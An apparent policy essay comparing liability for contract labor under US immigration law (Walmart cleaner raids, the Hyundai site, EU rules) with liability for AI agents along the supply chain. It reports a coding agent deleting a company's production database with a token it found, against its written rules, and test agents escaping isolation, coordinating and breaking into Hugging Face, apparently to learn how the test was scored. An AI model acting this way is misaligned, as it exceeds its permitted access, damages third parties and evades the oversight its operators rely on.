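On October 23, 2003, federal agents arrested cleaners at Walmart stores, many of whom were coming off night shifts. ICE (2006) counted about 245 arrests at some 60 stores in 21 states. The agents also searched Walmart's headquarters in Arkansas, according to CNN (2003). Contractors employed the cleaners, and Walmart said it had not known that any of them were unauthorized workers.

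Other reports give higher arrest totals. CBS News' *INS Agents Raid Wal-Mart Stores* gave more than 300, and Government Executive's *DHS calls on corporations to come clean on hiring illegal immigrants* (2005) gave 352, which may include earlier raids. According to Anderson's *Feds Arrest Illegals Cleaning Wal-Marts*, agents had arrested about 100 people at Walmart stores in four states in 1998 and 2001, and 13 cleaning contractors eventually pleaded guilty. By 2003, Walmart therefore had good reason to question whom its contractors were hiring.

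### How the case began and ended

The case grew out of a police inquiry and a financial investigation, not an inspection of hiring records. In 1998 police in Honesdale, Pennsylvania, began looking into whether unauthorized workers were cleaning the local Walmart. Meanwhile, state agents were examining irregular bank activity at several cleaning companies when the immigration service told them whom those companies employed. According to Government Executive, Christopher Walters owned all 12 companies in the eventual settlement. He recruited workers from 24 countries, brought them in on visitor visas and moved them from store to store.

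In March 2005 Walmart agreed to pay $11 million. It admitted no wrongdoing, and the government brought no criminal charges against the company or its staff. The 12 cleaning companies pleaded guilty to immigration crimes and forfeited another $4 million. ICE put the arrested cleaners into deportation proceedings.

The $11 million was the largest civil settlement until then over the hiring of unauthorized workers. Ordinary fines for 245 workers would have come to at most $490,000, based on the maximum of $2,000 per worker that Congress set in 1986 for a first order. But Walmart had just reported a yearly profit of $10.3 billion, so the settlement equaled a little over nine hours of profit.

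The settlement's other terms probably mattered more than the $11 million payment. Walmart had 18 months to set up a way to verify that its contractors were taking "reasonable steps" to obey immigration law. The 1986 Act does not require a contractor's customers to do this. Walmart also moved floor cleaning to its own employees, though CNN/Money's *Wal-Mart pays $11M over illegal labor* (2005) reported that it would keep using contractors for other maintenance.

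Eight months after the settlement, agents arrested 125 workers at a construction site for a Walmart distribution center in Pennsylvania. Some had used false documents to get jobs with a subcontractor, according to JURIST's *Wal-Mart immigration raid leads to deportations* (2005). JURIST's *Federal agents arrest 120 on immigration violations after Wal-Mart raid* (2005) reported Walmart's reply that the workers were a subcontractor's employees and that it required all subcontractors to obey the law.

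### What Walmart's managers knew

Most of the public evidence comes from an affidavit that immigration agents wrote to get the warrant for Walmart's headquarters. A judge unsealed it in November 2005, after the settlement. *Feds*, an Associated Press story published by Fox News, describes two episodes from it.

Walmart dropped one of Walters's companies in 1997 after raids around St. Louis found unauthorized workers in its stores. Walters told investigators that a Walmart vice president then advised him to set up several subsidiaries, so that if immigration agents caught one, he could keep Walmart's business through the others.

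In April 2003 an undercover investigator went with two contractors to a meeting at Walmart's headquarters. One contractor said repeatedly that many cleaning subcontractors were using illegal immigrants. The vice president in charge of store maintenance answered that "they load them up into one or two apartments" and pay them perhaps a dollar an hour.

Walmart called these remarks fragments of longer conversations and denied that any senior official had direct knowledge. Walters had an obvious motive to spread the blame, and his affidavit was never tested at trial. The remark about apartments is harder to dismiss, but it does not show that the vice president knew which crews were unauthorized or which stores they cleaned. Thomas Marino, the US attorney whose office handled the case, said he did not believe Walmart knew.

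The settlement papers are worded more carefully than Marino's statement. HispanicAd's *Wal-Mart & Government Settle Immigration Investigation* (2005) quotes their finding that Walmart lacked knowledge "at the time the independent contractors initially were hired". The papers leave open what Walmart learned in the following years, while it kept paying the contractors.

### The law on contract labor

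Under the U.S. Code, a firm that obtains someone's labor through a contract or subcontract counts as having hired that person if it knows the person is an unauthorized worker, and commits no offense if it does not know. The Code of Federal Regulations' *8 CFR § 274a.1* (2024) adds that the employer of contract labor is the contractor, "not the person or entity using the contract labor", so the customer has no forms to complete for those workers. In an example from the federal guidance in *Questions and Answers*, a building owner hires a construction company for renovations, and the company completes Form I-9 for its own staff while the owner completes none.

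Inspectors therefore cannot use the paperwork offense, the easier of the two to prove, against a firm that buys its labor through a contractor, and have to prove what the firm knew.

Under the regulation, whether someone is a contractor depends partly on who supplies the tools, who sets the hours and whether the person has other clients, not just on what the firm calls them. Some of Walmart's cleaners made a similar argument under federal wage law, claiming that Walmart was their real employer and owed them overtime. According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit's *Zavala v. Wal Mart Stores Inc* (2012), they submitted as evidence a detailed cleaning manual and a form contract that gave store managers the final say over crew members. Walmart disputed how widely its stores used the manual, and several managers denied that they could hire or fire anyone.

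The cleaners had worked in 180 stores in 33 states for 70 contractors and subcontractors, with different hours and pay, and the court ruled that their situations were too different for a collective case. Walmart resolved the named workers' wage claims one by one, and no trial decided who was right. Dividing the work among 70 firms had made it harder for the workers to sue together, whether or not anyone intended that.

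The law also gives a cautious firm a reason to avoid checking or supervising its contractors. If Walmart had inspected its contractors' papers, it might have learned something that made it liable. If it had supervised the crews more closely, it would have looked more like their employer. The rule against reckless disregard gives firms a reason to check, but the government has to prove recklessness too.

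### Three firms and one cleaner

Suppose Cholla Hotels, an invented chain, wants its lobbies cleaned overnight. Employing a cleaner lawfully would cost it $20 an hour. Instead, it pays a cleaning company $16 an hour, and that company passes the work to a small subcontractor for $14. The subcontractor recruits unauthorized workers and pays them $10 an hour in cash.

| Firm | Gain per hour of cleaning | What it sees |
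|---|---|---|
| Cholla Hotels | Saves $4 | An invoice, and a signed promise that the workers are legal |
| Cleaning company | Keeps $2 | The subcontractor's invoice, and perhaps some rumors |
| Subcontractor | Keeps $4 | The workers, their papers and their pay |

Suppose, as in the earlier example of the expected penalty, that inspectors who find the workers can prove the subcontractor's knowledge 20% of the time. To prove that the cleaning company knew, they also need an email or a witness showing that the subcontractor told it. If they get that evidence in a fifth of those cases, the chance falls to 4%. Proving that Cholla knew takes similar evidence that the cleaning company told it, and the same odds lower the chance to 0.8%. With a 10% chance of a visit and a 50% chance of finding the workers, Cholla's risk of a penalty in any year is 1 in 2,500, compared with 1 in 100 if it had hired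 the cleaners itself. It still saves $8,000 a year on each full-time cleaner.

The one-in-five figure is arbitrary, and in practice news can reach a firm through its contractors, as the affidavit suggests it did at Walmart. But a firm that prefers not to know can make that clear to its contractors.

Hiring through contractors also reduces *L*, the other costs of being caught. The Walmart cleaners alleged that when agents arrested a crew, a replacement crew arrived within hours, often from out of state. Glenn Valley Foods, which employed its workers directly, had no replacements ready.

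Avoiding fines is still a weak reason to use contractors. If Cholla hired the same cleaners directly at $10 an hour, it would save $10 an hour instead of the $4 it saves through the contractor. Using the contractor costs it an extra $12,000 a year per cleaner, while the expected penalty it avoids was $120 in the earlier example. A firm that makes this choice either overestimates the fines or wants something else from the contractor, such as help finding workers or protection from wage claims, unpaid taxes and bad publicity.

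### Whether the 1986 Act increased contracting

The best-studied case is California agriculture, where farm labor contractors recruit and supervise crews for a fee. In *Farm Labor Contractors, Turnover and IRCA's Impact on the Farm Labor Market*, Taylor and Thilmany (1991) estimated that over a third of the 900,000 people who held farm jobs in a typical year worked for contractors. In a 1989 survey, the state's farm employers reported making little effort to attract legal workers through better pay or conditions. They expected to hire more through contractors if seasonal labor became scarce.

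Taylor and Thilmany saw that contracting could grow whether or not the Act was working. If it was, contractors would have fewer workers, a larger share of them legal, and could reduce turnover by moving crews from farm to farm as each harvest ended. If it wasn't, contractors would keep recruiting new migrants, who would leave for something better as soon as they could.

To find out, they drew a random sample of farmworkers from California's unemployment insurance records for 1984 to 1988, with 3,792 observations, and modeled who changed main employer from one quarter to the next. About 65% of contractors' workers changed employer between quarters, compared with 39% of other workers. Contractors' workers earned $989 a quarter, while other workers earned $3,735. Part of the gap in turnover remained after they controlled for earnings, region, crop and experience. Turnover also rose over the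 period.

This is reasonable evidence that farms had not adjusted to a smaller legal workforce by the end of 1988, when the penalties began to apply to most of them. It is much weaker evidence about later years. The records also track workers by Social Security number, which is a weakness because these workers often borrowed or changed numbers. A federal survey found that fewer than 10% of the hundreds of thousands of farmworkers legalized by the Act were leaving agriculture, which counts against the rival explanation that they were leaving for other work.

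The study is even weaker evidence on whether the Act caused more contracting. Taylor and Thilmany report that farmers used contractors more after 1986 and that contractors split into smaller firms, which cost more to police. But the study had no comparison group of farms not covered by the law. Farmers also had older motives for using contractors, including holding down wages and keeping out unions.

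Wage data provide indirect evidence of hiring through contractors. After 1986, Latino workers' wages outside agriculture fell relative to those in agriculture, where the penalties took effect later, reversing the earlier trend. Non-Latino white workers' wages showed no such decline. Contractors taking a cut of wages would produce this pattern, but so would employers paying Latino workers less to offset the risk of a fine.

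Many American firms were contracting out cleaning, security and catering in these years, even in places with few unauthorized workers. The Act probably gave employers one more reason to do so.

### The Hyundai site in Georgia

On September 4, 2025, federal agents detained about 475 people at a construction site in Ellabell, Georgia, where Hyundai and LG Energy Solution were building a battery plant. Hyundai said that none of the detained worked for it directly. LG said that 47 of them were its own employees and about 250 worked for its contractors. Officials announced no criminal charges against any company when they announced the raid.

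More than 300 of the people detained were South Korean, and most flew home about a week later. *2025 Delivered Operational Shock, Not Just Policy Shifts, for HR Compliance* (Fay, 2026) treats the case as unusual because it involved workers on temporary visas, though officials said that some people at the site had entered illegally. For the visa holders, the question was whether their visas covered the work they were doing, which is hard for a firm two contracts away to judge.

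Hiring through contractors protected the battery plant's owners less than it had protected Walmart. A store can bring in new cleaners the next night, but few people can install battery-making equipment, and Hyundai expected a delay of at least two to three months. The threat of losing specialists gives a firm more reason to check its contractors than a $2,000 fine does.

### Europe's answer

The problem was foreseeable in 1986. In *Employer Sanctions in Europe*, Miller and Lovell (1987) warned that some European employers had shown "remarkable adaptiveness" in hiding behind subcontractors and dummy companies. They urged American officials to interpret the new ban as broadly as possible.

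The European Union tried to close the gap with a 2009 directive. If a subcontractor employs people who are in the country illegally, the contractor directly above it can be liable for the fine and for the workers' unpaid wages. Firms higher up are liable only if they knew about it. A contractor that has done the checks national law requires is exempt.

In the hotel example, the cleaning company would be liable for its subcontractor even if it knew nothing, but Cholla could still plead ignorance, so an extra layer of contracting would protect the firm at the top. The exemption is the better part of the design because it rewards a contractor for making checks that, under the American rule, can get it punished if they uncover violations.

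Such liability still depends on someone discovering the violation. In its 2021 review of the directive, the European Commission called for more inspections and found that migrants rarely used their right to complain and claim back pay. According to Taylor and Thilmany, earlier California laws that made farmers jointly liable with contractors for labor violations did not reduce the number of contractors, partly because enforcement relied on complaints and few workers complained. They still considered joint liability the most promising approach, provided that farmers could no longer escape it by keeping contractors at arm's length.

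### Contractors and AI agents

A registration law for AI agents would have the same gap as the 1986 Act if only the firm that runs an agent had to register it. Larch Travel could then rent an unregistered agent from a vendor, keep the savings and say that registration was the vendor's responsibility.

The European rule would work better here than in cleaning, because Larch could automatically check a rented agent every time it started work, which no hotel can do with a contractor's staff. A law could therefore make Larch liable for any unregistered agent it rents unless it has a log of a valid check.

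Counterparties could also help detect unregistered agents, because an agent has to contact the airline to book a seat, no matter how many firms are involved in deploying it. Walmart's store managers saw the cleaners at night, but checking a contractor's staff was not their job. If the airline had to verify every agent's signature, a firm could not hide an unregistered agent by adding another vendor, unless the agent passed as a human customer.

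Delegation between agents is harder to control. Larch's rented agent might pass part of a booking to a second company's agent, which might use a third, all within seconds. Senator Warner's draft requires the user's permission for such handovers, which would leave a record of who approved what. Inspectors rarely had such a record for cleaning crews. But if the request appears as a box that users click without reading, they will learn no more about the third agent than the hotel learns about its cleaners from Cholla's invoice.

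## PocketOS, Workday and responsibility along the AI supply chain

A hotel that contracts out its cleaning can at least find out which company employs the cleaners. An AI agent may run one company's model inside a second company's software and act on a third company's servers, and the firm using the agent may understand little about any of them. A law that holds deployers liable must specify which of these firms is the deployer, and it works best if that firm could have prevented the harm.

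### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS is a small company that makes software that car rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle records. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, its founder, Jer Crane, described how a coding agent deleted the company's main database on April 24, 2026. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool from Anysphere, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

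The agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system that developers use for testing. It tried to fix a credential problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. The deletion required an API token, a string of characters that serves as a password between programs, and the agent found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, but Railway accepted it for any operation. The agent sent one command, which no human had to confirm, and nine seconds later the volume was gone, along with the backups that Railway kept inside it.

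When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken, including one against running destructive commands that nobody had requested. A language model's explanation of its actions is weak evidence of why it took them, but Crane says the rules matched both Cursor's documented instructions and PocketOS's own.

Each of the four companies controlled something that could have prevented the loss:

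| Company | What it controlled | What might have prevented the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The model | Training that made it stop and ask before deleting anything |
| Anysphere | Cursor's standing instructions and guardrails | Blocking destructive commands, where the instructions only advised against them |
| PocketOS | The task, the files within the agent's reach, and its own backups | Keeping the token elsewhere, and a recent copy of the data with another host |
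| Railway | What a token permits and how deletion works | A narrower token, or a delay before deletion |

Railway accepted part of the blame. Its employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab explained in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the request carried a valid token, so the system honored it as it would a request from any script. Crane complained that Railway's tokens could not be limited at all. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, but that the process for creating one had not made clear which to choose. Railway's dashboard already delayed deletions by 48 hours, and the company has since extended the delay to deletion commands sent by programs.

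PocketOS and its customers bore the loss. On the Saturday morning, people came to collect rental cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day rebuilding them from payment histories, calendars and emails. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reported that the outage lasted 30 hours. The only backup then available was three months old, but Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reported that Railway eventually recovered the data. The damage was therefore much smaller than Crane first feared.

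If the data had stayed lost, PocketOS could have claimed little under the contracts. Cursor's *Terms of Service* make a user who turns on automatic code execution solely responsible for the results, including lost data. They also cap Anysphere's liability at six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater, so a firm paying $200 a month could recover at most $1,200. Some large customers negotiate their own agreements. Cursor has warned users since June 2025, ten months before the deletion, that they bear all the risks of the tool's suggestions, according to *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts* (Schneider, 2025). Railway's *Terms of Service* make customers responsible for the security of their credentials, cap damages and send disputes to arbitration.

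The rental businesses had presumably signed nothing with Anysphere, so its liability cap would not bind them. But American courts often reject negligence claims by outsiders who have lost only money, which would leave these businesses with a claim against PocketOS.

PocketOS was the deployer, since it put the agent to work. A law that held deployers liable for whatever their agents do would have made the smallest of the four companies pay, even though it was also a victim. That result is less unfair than it sounds, because PocketOS could have taken cheap precautions. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, points out that the agent broke its written instructions but never exceeded the access it had. Crane says he would not have stored the token had he known what it could do, which is a fair complaint against Railway, but a second copy of the data would have been useful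 whatever the token could do.

Registration alone would not have helped here, because it was already clear whose agent it was and the command carried PocketOS's own token. An agent ID might have helped if Railway had used it to tell agents from ordinary scripts and had required human approval before an agent deleted anything.

### Workday and its customers

In *Mobley v. Workday*, "agent" has its older legal meaning: a person or company that acts on another's behalf and under the other's control. The suit treats Workday itself as the agent of the employers that use its software to screen job applicants.

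*Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) recounts that Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that used Workday's screening platform and was rejected every time, often within minutes. In February 2023 Mobley sued Workday but none of the employers. He could do this because the federal statutes against job discrimination count an employer's agent as an employer, so the agent itself can be liable. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but allowed claims of disparate impact, which means that a practice screens out a protected group more than others, regardless of intent. Lin reasoned that the software took part in deciding who moved forward, rather than just applying the employers' criteria "in a rote way".

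The theory is weakest on control. At common law, an agent must be subject to its principal's control, but employers cannot see Workday's decision rules or supervise them as they run. Workday could argue that this makes it an independent contractor. Chang answers that a right of control is enough, even if the principal seldom uses it, and that employers have this right because they can switch features off, audit the results, override a rejection or end the contract. This answer is sound but broad, since a customer can drop almost any software supplier. Chang therefore also relies on what the software does, and separates vendors whose scores count toward the decision from vendors that only store applications.

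In May 2025 Lin provisionally approved a nationwide group action on the age claims, after Workday disclosed that its software had processed about 1.1 billion applications. In June 2026 she let claims under California law proceed because Workday has its headquarters in the state, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*. By September the applicants were seeking class status, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026).

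On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Lin to deny class status and to break up the group suing over age discrimination, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that Workday calls itself a vendor that "made none of the decisions" the plaintiffs challenge. The company argues that two different companies built the three disputed features, that each customer chooses whether and how to use them, and that there is no evidence the software ever scored most of the people who joined. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. No court has yet found that the software discriminated.

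Workday also notes that applicants report the same rejection or silence from the 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This proves little, because most job applications fail no matter who or what reads them, and only a comparison of rejection rates by age or race would show a difference. Workday's point about missing evidence is stronger, and troubling for any rule of this kind, because applicants can't tell whether a program scored their applications, and the records that would settle it belong to Workday and its customers.

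Walmart said that its contractors had done the hiring, while Workday blames its customers. If those customers blame the software, a rejected applicant may lose to both. Sometimes both will be partly right. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) describes how a résumé-reading program can be unbiased when tested alone and still contribute to discrimination once an employer combines it with a particular ranking program and cut-off score. Lin's reading of the law works better here than trying to identify a single deployer, because the employer remains liable for its hiring and the vendor can be liable too.

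### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI both built and ran the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but they communicated with one another and hundreds joined the attack. The evaluator METR concluded in August that they had mainly been trying to learn how the test was scored. Stan (2026) reported in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* that Anthropic's models had also breached other organizations during tests, and that nobody was sure who was liable when no human had ordered the break-in.

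Five days after Hugging Face announced the attack, OpenAI publicly disclosed that its agents were responsible. METR then examined the agents' reasoning and how they had worked together, which would have required records that outsiders rarely see. Tracing the attack therefore depended heavily on OpenAI's willingness to come forward. If the company responsible had less to lose from silence, or had kept no logs, Hugging Face might not have been able to identify the intruder.

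California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. According to the *Los Angeles Times*, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The claim concerns OpenAI's own carelessness, so the state does not have to prove that anyone ordered the attack. Foreseeability is likely to matter a lot because of how California has changed its AI rules.

### Law that already reaches deployers

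A firm does not escape liability just because software took the action. The law firm Baker McKenzie expects American courts to hold the people and companies behind an AI agent responsible, and it names several legal rules that would lead to that result.

Vicarious liability makes an employer responsible for what its employees do within the scope of their jobs, and a principal responsible for what its agents do within their authority. Authority is actual if the principal granted it, and apparent if the principal's conduct led an outsider to believe the agent had it. If Larch Travel's agent sells a customer insurance through Larch's own website, the customer has good reason to think Larch allowed the sale, even if Larch never meant to allow it. An employer can also be liable for conduct it prohibited if the employee was doing the job at the time. By analogy, PocketOS's rule against destructive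 commands might not protect it from a customer's claim.

Courts may hesitate over the analogy, because agency law developed for human agents. They could instead treat the software as a tool and the firm as the one acting, as the Ninth Circuit did with Perplexity's Assistant. Under vicarious liability, the victim need not show that Larch itself was careless, but if the agent is only a tool, the victim usually must. For contracts, a federal law from 2000 says an agreement made by an "electronic agent" can stand as long as the program's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound", but leaves judges to decide when it is.

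California enacted a more direct rule in 2025, which bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing as a defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule covers both vendors and deployers. It does not create a new claim, and defendants can still raise causation, foreseeability and comparative fault (the share of blame that belongs to others).

If a rental business in California sued PocketOS for lost bookings, PocketOS could not use the defense that the agent acted on its own. It could still argue that nobody would expect a token for managing domains to allow deleting a database, and that Railway was mostly to blame.

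Foreseeability therefore has to serve some of the purpose that the knowledge standard served for employers. A deployer that never tests its agent learns less about what might go wrong, but ignorance should be a weaker defense here than it was for Saguaro Linen's manager. Negligence depends on what a reasonable firm would have expected, and after several well-publicized deletions and break-ins, a reasonable firm would anticipate more of these risks than it did in 2025.

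Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), took a similar position on autonomy at a Reuters event on September 25, 2026, where Brinsa reports he said he would keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". He said that when AI companies have claimed a system escaped human control, the audit trails later showed it doing what someone had told it to do. He wants to use the FTC's existing powers, and suggested that its authority over companies that fail to disclose data breaches could extend to AI developers.

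The factual claim is too simple; nobody told Cursor's agent to delete the database, and its written rules forbade it. But Ferguson's legal conclusion does not depend on that claim, because a person chose the model, stored the token and set the approval rules.

His position is also narrower than it sounds. In 2024, as a commissioner, Ferguson dissented when the FTC acted against Rytr, an AI writing service that could generate fake consumer reviews. He argued that a supplier of a product with lawful uses is liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use it to break the law. The FTC dropped its order against Rytr in December 2025. On the day of his dissent, he supported a case against DoNotPay for deceiving consumers about what its AI could do. So a vendor has more reason to worry about Ferguson's FTC if it exaggerates its safeguards than if it doesn't ask what its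 customers are doing. This is close to the rule for firms that buy contract labor. His position doesn't bind courts, and a later chairman could abandon it.

### Agents that start agents, foreign hosts and empty companies

These rules work when a solvent firm within reach of the courts gave the agent its instructions. Each of those conditions can fail.

*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent launches several others, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. Nobody can sue the software, because in law it is property. The user gave a lawful and very general instruction, but direct liability for copyright infringement normally requires a deliberate act of copying. Indirect liability requires specific knowledge of the copying or an ability to supervise it. The developer can reply that its product has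 many lawful uses.

Mukherjee and Chang propose that courts look at how the system operated (what goal it pursued, what it could predict, what safeguards it had) and map the links between each agent and the people behind it. This would help, but they somewhat overstate the gap in liability, because a victim who sues for negligence can point to the decision to let an agent launch others without limits. The gap does exist under laws that require intent or knowledge, including much of the law on copyright and hacking.

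The map also needs records from every firm in the chain. If each of five firms independently has a 90% chance of having kept usable logs, the chance of reconstructing the whole chain is 59%. A rule that made the firm at the start of the chain keep the record, or answer for what is missing, would avoid relying on all five firms' logs.

Foreign vendors and hosts create a problem that hardly arose with employer sanctions, because a laundry or an onion field that employs workers in the US has to be in the US. If Larch rents an agent from a foreign vendor, an American court can still reach Larch. But if the deployer is also abroad, a victim can win a judgment and find nothing to collect, and courts generally do not enforce another country's fines. Logs on foreign servers may also be out of reach. American courts can still reach the domestic end of the transaction, such as the airline or the payment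 company, which is a good reason to give counterparties some duty to check, whether or not they are at fault.

Companies run by AI agents could be easy to find but unable to pay. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) describes a draft law that would create the Artificial Intelligence Company, a new type of business with an AI agent as its legally recognized manager. These companies would operate as tests under state supervision. Delaware matters because nearly 2.3 million businesses have registered there, including more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500. As of November 19, 2026, nobody had introduced the draft in the legislature.

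Some businesses already work roughly this way. Quinn's example is a San Francisco shop where an AI agent called Luna manages inventory and prices and hires the staff. State recognition has an advantage over that informal arrangement, because a supervised company is registered and a regulator knows it exists.

But owners of a company normally lose only what they put into it. Suppose someone starts such a company with $5,000 and its agent takes $400 deposits from 300 customers for furniture that never arrives. If the deposits are gone, the customers have $120,000 in claims against a company with $5,000, so they would recover about four cents on the dollar. Courts sometimes let creditors pursue the owners of a company that never had enough money for its business, but such cases are slow and uncertain. If the manager were human, victims could also sue the manager personally for fraud, and prosecutors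 could bring charges. An AI manager has no money and cannot go to prison, so the threat of liability has to deter the owners. A bond or compulsory insurance would therefore matter more for these companies than for ordinary ones.

Under the Delaware draft, the state's public records law would also not cover many of the records that the companies give to regulators. Some secrecy is reasonable to protect trade secrets, but extending it to reports of harm would be a mistake, because customers and insurers need those reports to judge whether an agent is safe to deal with.

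### Shadow principals and small deployers

*AI Agents' Shadow Principals* (Lee, 2025) makes the most developed legal argument for looking beyond the deployer for responsibility. An agent supposedly acts for its user, but the companies that design, build and market it keep a persistent and largely hidden influence over what it does. Lee calls these companies shadow principals. Agency law has no good way to deal with such a party, and Lee would adapt the law's existing tools rather than discard them.

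Lee's description of this influence fits the cases well. Anysphere wrote standing instructions for PocketOS's agent, and Perplexity's servers chose which Amazon pages a customer's browser opened. Lee also describes the influence as incomplete, which affects how much a developer should pay. Anthropic, for example, could not have known that one of Cursor's customers had left a powerful token in a file.

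A small company that writes software for car rental firms cannot examine a model's training, and Sharma and Molamohammadi report that employers often get only summaries of the hiring tools for which they are legally responsible. Strict liability on the deployer alone would punish such firms for defects they cannot find, much like fining an honest laundry manager for hiring workers with convincing forged documents.

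The laundry manager's only protection was to turn applicants away, but a deployer can keep an agent out of production data, cap its spending and require a person to approve deletions without understanding the model. The objection is therefore strong against liability for an agent's general behavior but weak against liability for the access it had. Hiring software needs its access to do its job, so an employer has less of this protection, though it can still compare rejection rates across groups and override the scores.

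Shared liability could follow that division. An injured outsider could collect the full amount from any firm at fault, and the firms would then divide the cost among themselves. Suppose a deletion costs rental businesses $200,000, and a court assigns 40% of the blame to the host, 30% to the maker of the coding tool and 30% to the deployer. The deployer could pay the $200,000 and recover $140,000 from the other two. But a contract that caps the toolmaker's liability at $1,200 would reduce its $60,000 share to that amount. Small deployers would therefore gain little from shared liability unless the law also limited such caps where outsiders are hurt.

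Vendors would reply that they cannot insure every customer's business for the price of a subscription. Whether this is true depends on how often customers suffer large losses, and nobody has published that rate. If one customer in 100,000 lost $500,000 each year, covering the losses would cost $5 per customer, which a vendor could easily add to its price. If the rate were one in 1,000, it would cost $500 per customer, more than many small firms pay for the tool. Vendors are in the best position to know which rate is closer, and a duty to report serious incidents would let everyone else find out.

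If vendors paid for all the losses, deployers would have less reason to guard their tokens. Comparative fault, which California preserved, is therefore a better basis for dividing losses than strict liability for either side.

The small deployer's objection does not apply to a company that both builds and runs an agent. OpenAI could inspect its models, test environment and logs, but Hugging Face could inspect none of them. Strict liability would be fair for a developer whose own agents break into other people's systems, and the victim would not have to argue about what the developer should have foreseen.

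## Who was fined and who was arrested

A liability rule deters firms only if regulators enforce it, and the United States seldom enforced its hiring law against employers. The immigration service sent employers 417 notices of intent to fine them in fiscal year 1999, and its successor, ICE, sent three in fiscal year 2004. GAO's *Immigration Enforcement* (2005) also found that the time investigators spent on workplaces fell from about 240 work-years in 1999 to about 90 in 2003, or from 9% to 4% of their total work.

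A notice opens a case that may end in a final order to pay, a settlement or a dismissal. Final orders are therefore a better guide to what employers paid, and the Congressional Research Service's *Immigration-Related Worksite Enforcement* (2015) lists them for 1999 to 2014. The table compares selected years with the number of people agents arrested at workplaces on immigration charges, most of them ordinary workers. (The 1999 arrests are GAO's count.)

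| Fiscal year | Final orders to employers | Total fines | Immigration arrests at workplaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 215 | $1.7 million | 2,849 |
| 2003 | 52 | $0.3 million | 445 |
| 2006 | 0 | $0 | 3,667 |
| 2008 | 18 | $0.7 million | 5,184 |
| 2010 | 237 | $7.0 million | 1,224 |
| 2014 | 642 | $16.3 million | 541 |

In 2008, near the end of the Bush administration's campaign of raids, ICE arrested 288 people for every employer it ordered to pay a fine. The Obama administration then moved staff from raids to audits of I-9 forms, and by 2014 the orders outnumbered the arrests. The 642 orders that year still reached fewer than 0.02% of US employers. Fines peaked at $22.6 million in fiscal year 2016, according to Phenomenal World's *Wages of Citizenship* (2025).

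### Why fines were few and small

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the government moved many investigators to national security work. In 2003 ICE headquarters told its field offices to ask permission before opening a workplace case outside critical infrastructure, such as at a restaurant or farm. Between October 2004 and early May 2005, about 77% of new cases concerned places such as airports and nuclear power plants. Some field staff told GAO that this focus missed most industries that draw unauthorized workers. Political pressure from employers also limited enforcement, especially in farming and meatpacking.

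ICE blamed the decline in notices mainly on forged documents, which let employers claim ignorance, and on the 1996 amendment that lets them correct minor errors on the form. GAO noted that the amendment took effect three years before the decline began. Forgery was also common before the decline, since most of the cards that inspectors examined in 1989 were counterfeit. Forgery helps explain why there were only 417 notices in a good year, but the loss of staff and the new priorities explain the fall to three much better.

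Fines also cost more to impose than they brought in. Agents spent 240 work-years and issued 417 notices, or about seven months of work per notice. ICE estimated that an agent would cost about $170,000 in fiscal year 2006, which puts the cost of a notice near $100,000. The average final order in 1999 was for about $7,800. The comparison is rough, because the same agents also made nearly 3,000 arrests and the cost estimate comes from a later year, but no plausible correction would close a gap of more than tenfold.

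When an employer contested a fine, ICE's lawyers had to choose between accepting less and spending more on the case than the fine was worth. Staff at 11 of the 12 field offices GAO interviewed had seen fines reduced this way. Some officials believed employers treated the reduced fines as a cost of doing business. ICE did get better at collecting fines, and by June 2005 it had collected the full amount on about 94% of the invoices it had sent since 1999.

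A regulator of AI agents would have the same trouble with contested fines. Automated tests like those that could catch an undeclared shopping agent would make violations easier to find, but lawyers would still have to argue over each penalty. Deregistration would give the regulator a stronger position, because the firm would have to appeal while its agents stayed locked out. But a court might suspend the order during the appeal, particularly if the firm's whole business depended on its agents.

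### What an employer could expect to pay

In the last two years of the Biden administration, Phenomenal World reports, the government collected nearly $27 million in fines from 360 companies. The United States has more than 7 million business establishments. The expected fine for an average establishment follows in three steps:

1. ICE fined about 180 companies a year, so the chance of a fine was about 1 in 39,000 a year.

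2. The average fine was about $75,000.

3. Multiplying the two gives about $2 a year.

Most establishments presumably hire no unauthorized workers, so this figure is too low for those that do. Nobody knows how many do. If a tenth of them (700,000) did and received all the fines, their chance of being fined would rise to about 1 in 3,900 and their expected fine to about $19 a year.

An employer that saves $1 an hour by hiring one unauthorized worker full-time saves $2,080 over a work-year of 2,080 hours, more than a hundred times the expected fine. To make the violation unprofitable at $75,000 a fine, ICE would have to fine about 1 in 36 of these employers every year, or about 19,400 instead of 180.

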